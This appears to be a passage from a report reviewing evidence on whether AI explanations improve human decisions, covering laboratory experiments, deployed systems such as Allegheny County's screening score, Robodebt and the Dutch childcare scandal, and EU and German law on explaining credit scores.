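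People can follow good advice more often without deciding better because they may also reject bad advice less often. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade report on a newer version of the study, calls the rejection of a wrong recommendation a "productive override". Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Without reasons, an evaluator overrides ten of the wrong ones and ten of the right ones, and so makes 80 right decisions. With reasons, the evaluator overrides only five of each and still makes 80 right decisions. Agreement rises from 80 to 90 percent, but the loss of five productive overrides offsets the five mistakes avoided.

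In the real experiment, Wright reports that evaluators were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and that the reasons led them to turn down more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. Such errors are hard to notice in an ordinary competition because later judges never see the strong proposals rejected at the first screening, though they can still remove weak ones that pass it.

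*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that evaluators who looked more closely at the AI's objective grounds for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they could read its reasons. When the grounds were subjective, closer attention led to more agreement with the AI. One likely explanation is that evaluators can check an objective claim against the proposal but have little to check in a judgement about quality.

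### Medical students, school results and used cars

Other experiments have measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. In Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital assessed 15 real cases each. They estimated how likely each diagnosis was, saw advice from GPT-4 and then revised their estimates. They earned more money for more accurate estimates. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

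Because the students gave probabilities, the researchers could calculate how reliable they took the AI to be. GPT-4 was right 73.4 percent of the time, so a student who thought two diagnoses were equally likely should have given the one it picked a probability of 73.4 percent. With explanations, the students treated correct advice as if the AI's accuracy were 88.2 percent and wrong advice as if it were 79.2 percent. They sensed some difference between good and bad advice but gave both too much weight. Students who were unsure at the start were affected most, gaining 13.8 points from correct advice and losing 14.4 from wrong advice.

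Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasively the explanations were worded. They asked 320 people to predict whether a pupil would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave its prediction alone or with reasons in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of these styles significantly changed people's accuracy.

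People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave only a prediction. The extreme style had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance occurred in cases where the AI was wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, but this feedback did not give explanations the advantage that Berger and colleagues had found in their review of earlier studies. However, 20 cases may be too few for people to learn when to distrust an argument.

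The most favourable result comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 percent of the time. For participants shown a single overall verdict, adding reasons raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points, from 61.8 to 63.9 percent. For those also shown separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, adding reasons raised the share by 3.8 points, from 63.1 to 66.9 percent.

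Mishra and colleagues call this a rise in appropriate reliance, which they measure as the share of correct decisions. But people who followed every recommendation would have scored 75 percent, so anything that made participants agree with the recommendations more often was likely to raise their score. Reasons raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, though that change could be due to chance.

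These rates show how little the participants' agreement revealed about the quality of the advice. Without reasons, the share of accepted advice that was right was

(0.75 × 0.699) ÷ (0.75 × 0.699 + 0.25 × 0.600) = 0.778

With reasons, it was 0.782. In both cases, the advice people accepted was only about three points more accurate than the advice as a whole.

The next table shows the effect of adding reasons to bare advice, in percentage points, for the three experiments where it can be calculated.

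| Experiment | AI accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 83% | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| Khanna and colleagues | 73% | +4.3 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 75% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +2.9 |

Khanna and colleagues report a net effect of 3.2 points for their experiment, but that figure includes only the gain from correct advice (0.734 × 4.3). Subtracting the loss from wrong advice leaves 1.9 points.

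A lender with an accurate system might be happy with a gain of two or three points, but it could probably get the same gain more cheaply by telling its officers how accurate the system is and encouraging them to follow it. If the lender employs officers to catch the system's mistakes, the column for wrong advice matters most, and all three figures in it are negative.

### What people learn from wrong reasons

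Reasons can also affect decisions that people later make without the system. In Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues' *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), 160 people learned to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart. Those with AI support always received the right answer, but for some of them GPT-4o justified it with features of a different style. Everyone then classified six more buildings alone and described each style in their own words.

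| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct reasons | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong reasons | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The results give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong reasons impaired people's ability to do the task. People who had read wrong reasons were not significantly less accurate afterwards than people who had seen only the answers or people who had read correct reasons, but their descriptions of the styles were significantly worse than those of people who had seen only the answers.

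With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. Taken at face value, the results suggest that people can learn to give the right answer while learning the wrong reasons for it. A loan officer, for example, could make acceptable decisions but defend them with criteria unrelated to whether applicants repay, and the problem might appear only when an auditor asks for an explanation.

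### Persuasion and justification

An argument is persuasive if it changes people's minds. It justifies a decision if its claims are true and support the conclusion well. GPT-4V's argument about the irregular mole could persuade a reader, but it did not justify a diagnosis of melanoma. A dry table of repayment records might justify refusing a loan without persuading anyone.

AI systems have become very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, but the AI systems still shifted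 opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people gave an average of about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity when an AI, rather than a professional fundraiser, tried to persuade them.

The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

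The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups in these experiments. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, so false claims apparently helped too. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

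Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for politics but less so for lending, where a loan officer decides within minutes of reading the argument.

These conversations differ from ordinary explanations because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and most policy questions have no agreed right answer. A lender would not normally tell its system to persuade the officer. But Marusich and colleagues found the clearest rise in reliance with neutral reasons, so a model may influence people without being told to. An officer who tells an auditor that the system's argument was convincing has therefore given very little evidence about whether the decision was right.

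### Attempts to make written arguments more useful

One simple remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants diagnose each photograph first, while others saw the AI's diagnosis first and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The order made no difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but more participants fell into the deferential group when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Among physicians, this rise was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the diagnosis came with written reasons.

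Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians diagnose first. They base this on this imperfect measure of deference, but their result is consistent with the earlier experiment on apartment prices, in which seeing the formula did no harm to people who had already made their own estimates. Mishra and colleagues cite similar evidence that making people think before they accept advice reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. A busy lender may not want its staff to make that effort on every application.

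Another approach is to present arguments on both sides. In the used-car experiment, the AI's verdict based on the photographs contradicted its verdict based on the technical details in half the cases. Some participants could see both verdicts, and some of them also read the reasons for each. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the advice more often, although it was no more accurate in those cases. Showing the separate verdicts lowered the average rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent.

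This was a hard test for two-sided arguments. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Ignoring disagreements therefore did not make people less accurate, but they were wrong to treat agreement as proof that the advice was right. In real systems, disagreement often signals a difficult case, and people might learn to use it if they were told this. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling them, and explaining the conflict itself instead of printing two separate arguments.

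Earlier studies give mixed results. A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on it less, whether or not the AI was right. Inconsistencies within a single explanation worked better because they reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Users of another system, which discussed each point of disagreement with them, relied on it more appropriately than users given a conventional explanation.

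Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They estimate by calculation that this would be worth 25 to 40 percent more than explaining every recommendation, but the estimate depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. The policy would also withhold reasons in the doubtful cases, where an applicant is most likely to ask for them.

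Linking each claim to its source may be the most promising idea, because it makes checking easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer. A link to the relevant sentence could reduce that work to a few seconds. Research that Mishra and colleagues cite also suggests that whether people can check a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they see an explanation.

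A link can show that a claim is true, but the conclusion may still not follow from that claim. Anyone could have confirmed from the photograph that the two halves of the irregular mole did not match, but the mole was harmless.

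## Deployed systems: what staff did and what inquiries found

In most experiments on AI advice, the researcher knows the right answer and participants know little beyond what is on the screen. Staff at work often have other information, but they have less time and may be held responsible for the result. Some of the best evidence on how they treat a computer's advice exists only because of a technical fault.

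### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-protection call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, two models estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance of another report. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the case and decides whether to send an investigator. If a removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it. The screener gets no explanation of the score but can open the records used to calculate it.

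After the launch, the software fed some wrong values, often zeros, into the models. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw up to December 2017 with the scores that the models should have given. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30 percent of the others. Among the families investigated, the agency offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. The screeners had apparently noticed signs of danger in the call or the records that the displayed score did not reflect.

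Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit anyway, since their correct score could have been 17. But lower on the scale, screeners treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

These comparisons use the corrected score as the standard, but that score is still only a prediction. Some records changed as cases developed, for example when investigators identified a different perpetrator, so a recalculated score could include facts that nobody knew at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

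The researchers credit the screeners' success mainly to their access to the original records and their experience of doing the job before the score existed. They are unsure whether explanations would have helped. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, because a zero would look odd for a family with a long history. But it might also have persuaded busy screeners that they didn't need to open the records. Even an ideal decision-maker could have learned something from seeing the values the model used, because it was not using the correct records that the screeners had.

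### A trial of a similar score

Allegheny County introduced the score for all its screeners at once, so nobody can compare them with similar screeners who had no score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and the family's scores were shown or hidden at random.

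Children whose teams had access to the scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the usual significance threshold). The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall.

Access to the tool did not lead the teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children, so their results did not come from following the score. The score mostly summarised a family's past contact with the agency and left out the new allegation. The teams' notes suggest that, with this summary, they paid more attention to information the score did not cover, such as a recent change in the household. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the main result, because the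 law did not allow a comparison group in which decisions were based on the score alone.

This looks like complementary performance, which laboratory studies seldom find. The teams achieved it knowing what the tool predicted and what kinds of data it used, but without an explanation of any score. The tool was a regression, a fairly simple type of model, but its designers and the county had agreed not to disclose which of several hundred possible inputs it used. Secrecy can therefore make even a simple model untraceable in practice. The trial can't show whether explanations would have increased the benefit, because neither group received any.

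### Radiologists who disagreed with the computer

Radiologists often work without a colleague to discuss each case, and they see many cases a day. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. In each department, radiologists formed an opinion before seeing a neural network's result, which came without reasons. In most of the cases observed, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion and left the radiologist less certain than before.

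In the chest department, the tool circled possible lung nodules on CT scans. The radiologists re-examined each circled area by scrolling through the neighbouring images, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One radiologist, shown three possible nodules he had not marked, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The radiologists regularly changed their minds in this way, and those who overruled the tool were more confident because they had checked.

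The breast radiologists mostly ignored their tool. Each assessed over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each patient. The tool marked many areas they had already judged harmless, and they usually glanced at these again and moved on.

The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists compared the X-ray with textbook pictures for each year of age, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. When their answer differed from the tool's, the radiologists could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their answer.

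All three tools were equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the chest radiologists used the advice. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that use depended on whether radiologists thought the tool could detect things they missed, how much time they had and how much other material they could check. A CT scan has hundreds of images to search, while a hand X-ray has one. The study covered only three departments, too few to separate these causes. It did not measure accuracy, so the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool.

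Users of the bone-age tool set its answers aside even though, in published tests, it had matched radiologists' judgements of normal or abnormal development in over 95 percent of cases. This counts against the view of one leader of AI research at the hospital, who told the researchers that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. The users wanted to know whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which some of them considered a less reliable guide. Software that highlights the influential parts of an X-ray could have shown them, but the hospital had not installed it. A similar feature would not have given the breast radiologists any more time.

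### Reviews and recent studies in healthcare

Few researchers have studied explanations in working clinics. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. Thirteen of the 45 measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were especially harmful when the AI was wrong. These counts ignore the studies' size and quality, but they are consistent with the very small average benefit in experiments with other participants.

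Jackson and colleagues found only one study that followed clinicians over time and none that gave them feedback on their performance. Hospitals therefore have almost no evidence about whether their staff will learn when to distrust a tool.

Whole AI systems have done better in trials than explanations have. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials and found a positive direction of effect in 74.1 percent of them. In some of these trials, staff ignored much of the AI's advice. In one, the AI found far more diagnoses that seemed to be missing from patients' records than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and the quality of care did not significantly improve.

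Healthcare workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) wanted to know when a system's output might be unreliable, which features had shaped it and which alternatives the system had evaluated. One had found the tools too opaque to learn from during training, and learned to use them only after developing independent judgement in other ways. This account supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' concern that Allegheny County screeners who start work after the score's introduction may never acquire the skill that let their predecessors correct it.

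*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff as they used a prototype that explained its proposed rosters. The study concluded that an explanation's placement, timing and prominence also help determine whether it is useful. Managers can't benefit from explanations they don't notice, though the study was small and tested only a prototype.

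### Robodebt

Public inquiries examine systems that have already failed, so they cannot show how often similar systems work well, and they have no comparison group. Witnesses also describe their decisions years later, when they may have reputations to protect. But inquiries can obtain internal documents that researchers rarely see. Australia's royal commission on the welfare scheme known as Robodebt received over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

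Robodebt began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare department with their tax records. Where the two differed, it often divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit for each.

An invented example shows the mistake. A student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 in each. The student then leaves the benefit for a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and so earns $26,000 over the year. Under the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200. Averaging gives the student an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the calculated benefit is

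500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100

The scheme would then demand $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,200, although the student owes nothing.

The formula works for someone with the same income all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who reported to the royal commission, writes in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for the many people without standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

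Robodebt was about as traceable as a decision system can be, and the student's debt could be fully explained in a few sentences. But many people received notices that did not clearly explain the averaging. They had to disprove the alleged debts with payslips, and some of the debts dated back to 2010–11. An explanation of the calculation would have helped them see what was wrong, but they would still have needed the payslips to prove it.

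The rule's simplicity helped critics find the flaw quickly. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the department went on using the same method for everyone else. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when the Federal Court ruled against it.

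By then the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reports. It had collected over $750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023), or about $2,000 each. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. In July 2023 the royal commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It criticised individual officials and the agencies that should have supervised them, including the ombudsman's office, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful, which was clear enough to act on without a better explanation of the calculation.

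### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare and later recovers money from those it thinks were not entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model, trained on past cases, to choose applications for officials to check. The inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no information about why the scores were high. Parents generally did not know that the score existed, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. An official who could see that foreign nationality had raised a score might have objected, though some might have preferred not to look, as many participants did in Chan's experiment on biased loan ratings.

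Much of the damage happened after the authority had selected a family. If parents could not prove that they had paid all of their own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might owe the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Many parents also came under suspicion because investigators were targeting their childcare agency, whatever their own score. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not have ended either practice.

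Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. A parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the facts. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021, although the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

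*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of an opaque welfare-fraud model in another part of Dutch government, argues that research on explanations rarely considers the institutions in which models operate. The childcare scandal shows why that matters, because its worst rule was a legal one that officials applied after the model had run.

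Amsterdam later tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check tool helped caseworkers choose which welfare applications to investigate, and the city promised in the national register of algorithms that the tool would show which data had led to each flag. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city chose an explainable model over more opaque ones, adjusted it after early tests revealed ethnic bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. In a 2023 pilot, the tool was still biased and worked no better than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

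Explanations of individual flags are a poor way to find this kind of bias. Each flag might have a sensible explanation, such as a missing document, even if the tool wrongly flags one group twice as often as another. Amsterdam found the problem by testing the tool and comparing groups before adopting it for everyone, and this test would have worked equally well on an opaque model.

### Boston's school timetable

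The dispute over Boston's school timetable was mainly about which goals the city should pursue, whereas in the welfare cases officials got facts or law wrong. In 2017 the city's school department worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on new school start times. They wanted teenagers to start later, young children to get home before dark, pupils with special needs to have priority, start times to be distributed more fairly, and the city to spend less on buses. The department counted 1.8 octodecillion possible timetables, a number with 58 digits.

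The MIT software looked for timetables on what INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* calls the efficiency frontier. A timetable is on the frontier if improving it on one criterion always makes it worse on another. Software can find such timetables, but choosing among them is a political decision about, for example, how much extra bus spending an hour of a teenager's sleep is worth.

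The new timetable achieved several of its aims. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that 94 percent of high schools would start after 8 a.m., up from 27 percent. But 17 schools, most of them for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school's day would end at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, so working parents would have to find and pay for afternoon childcare.

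Parents could see the new times and the department's general aims, but not why a particular school's time had changed. The Henderson School teaches disabled children alongside others and includes high-school pupils, so the stated priorities seemed to protect it on both counts, but its opening time still moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One parent told WBUR that families were "all confused as to why our times changed at all". The department suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers, but did not offer to rerun the software for a single school.

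The department could have given the Henderson parents a useful answer by rerunning the software to find the best timetable with their school opening at 8:30. It could then have reported how much more the buses would cost and which other schools would have to change their opening times, and parents could have argued about whether the change was worth it. A record of the software's search through the possible timetables would not have given them this information.

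Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article against the city's process, but partly changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that most people would have supported the timetable if they had understood its aims. That may be too optimistic, because understanding the aims would not have solved practical problems such as collecting a child at two o'clock. According to WBUR, many of the protesters already supported later starts for high schools, and objected to what the change would do to their own children's day.

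People also disagreed about whether the plan was fair. According to Ito, the existing start times were unfair mainly to lower-income families, and the new ones would have corrected this partly at the expense of better-off families. He recalls a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, in a school system where white families make up about 15 percent. A single photograph is weak evidence about thousands of objectors, and QUEST, a Boston parents' group, publicised the claim that the plan would harm families of colour. In September 2018, nine months after the plan was abandoned, the *Boston Globe* published an interactive article that showed readers the trade-offs between costs, health and parents' preferences.

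Superintendent Tommy Chang had withdrawn the timetable on 22 December 2017, 15 days after announcing it. In his letter, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the timetable would have met its academic goals but admitted that it disrupted families more than the department had intended.

Boston's parents won in about two weeks, although none of them could have followed the computation they were opposing. Robodebt continued for almost three years after critics publicly attacked its rule, which anyone could check with a calculator. The parents could confront the responsible officials at a public meeting before the plan took effect, and the city could back down without refunding anyone. People who received Robodebt notices mostly faced the department alone, and each successful appeal threatened a source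 of revenue.

Boston's quick reversal left in place the old start times, which Chang's letter described as inequitable. Families who would have gained from the new timetable had received no adverse decision they could contest, and many may never have known what they had lost.

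## Law and court rulings: explaining and contesting a decision

People who are refused a loan in the European Union can demand an explanation under at least two laws. The laws differ mainly in how large a part a computer must have played in the refusal.

The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law permits it or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still put their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information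 about the logic involved" in such decisions. Article 16 lets them demand the correction of errors in their data.

A lender that has an employee confirm every refusal avoids Article 22 only if the employee has real influence over the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a dispute over several drivers whose accounts Uber had blocked for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that the review was more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

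The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 avoids this dispute because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. Since 20 November 2026, Article 18 has applied to most consumer loans up to €100,000 whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. They can also express their own view and ask the lender to review a refusal. The lender must do so, but it does not have to change the decision. Germany's version, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dates from May 2026. The loan applicant could use these rights against the second lender, and also against the first if a computer adds up its points, whether or not a loan officer took part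 in the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would add a third right. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one like it, so it matters less for loans than for, say, job applications.

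It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027. In the European Commission's proposal, the delay covered the first three sections of Chapter III of the act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to any system.

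| Law | Part the computer must have played | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The whole decision, or a score that largely settled it | Information about the logic, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Any part of the credit assessment | An explanation and a review by the lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An output on which someone based the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

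### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR row includes scores because of a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates credit scores and sends them to banks, which decide whether to lend. A person who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

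In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in case C-634/21. It held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer whose score is too low. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, says the ruling greatly strengthened consumers' rights.

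Under this test, the outcome can depend on what staff do with a score. Suppose the second lender lets its officers override the 0.72, but they do so in only 1% of cases. The lender would find it hard to argue that the officers, rather than the model, make the decisions. Records of how often officers disagree with the score, and how often they are right to, would be better evidence than a policy saying that humans decide.

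The ruling also meant that producing such a score fell under the ban in Article 22 unless an exception applied. Germany responded with a new § 37a in its Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. Six days later, the country's data protection authorities took the view in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026) that the provision lifts the ban but does not itself permit anyone to process personal data. A credit bureau still needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person it scores.

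### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean anything from one sentence to the full source code. The Court of Justice narrowed its meaning in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau, had rated the customer a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the rating, and the bureau argued that its method was a trade secret.

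The court ruled in case C-203/22 that the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. That wording in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A language model's plausible account of why somebody might be a poor risk would not meet this requirement, however clear it was.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, so the second lender could not comply by publishing its model's parameters. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant could then learn that a clean payment record would have raised the output from 0.72 to 0.81.

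If the bureau claims that information is a trade secret, it may have to show that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. National law cannot give secrecy priority in every case. Disclosure to the court or authority allows an expert to check a method that the customer never sees, although the customer must then trust the expert's conclusion.

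Two months later, a German regional court made a more specific order in LG Bayreuth (2025). It told a credit bureau to state, for each item of data it had used, what the claimant's score would have been without that item. It also awarded her €3,000 in damages. A list like this would quickly show how much a wrongly recorded missed payment had lowered the score. But, like any list of single corrections, it could mislead a person with two negative entries that share one penalty, because removing either entry alone would leave the penalty in place.

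### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about how much SCHUFA must explain. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one in which a man had received a letter listing his stored data and every score SCHUFA had sent to firms in the past year. The scores sent to a single bank ranged from a 2.13 to a 22.43 percent chance that he would meet his obligations. The letter gave no reason for such large differences.

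The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the criteria that most influenced a claimant's scores, and to explain how meaningful those scores were. The Federal Court of Justice overturned this order and sent all four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA won its appeals, but the Federal Court's reasoning still helps consumers considerably.

The Federal Court of Justice disagreed with the Dresden court's view that it was irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. A person can demand an explanation of how SCHUFA calculated a score only if another firm relied decisively on that score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This probably excludes the "base score" that SCHUFA says it calculates only for consumers' own information.

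Consumers can rarely see how a bank reached its decision, so the court made it much easier for them to prove that the score was decisive. They only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a firm and that an adverse decision followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut this. SCHUFA could not do so simply by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess credit risk themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice. Six other higher regional courts had required more proof from consumers.

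Once the right applies, a letter like the one from 2023 is not enough. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the letter rated each of SCHUFA's types of information, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" downwards. The court held that SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at those ratings and weighs the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as the wide range of scores for one bank. SCHUFA cannot refuse merely by saying that this would reveal a trade secret.

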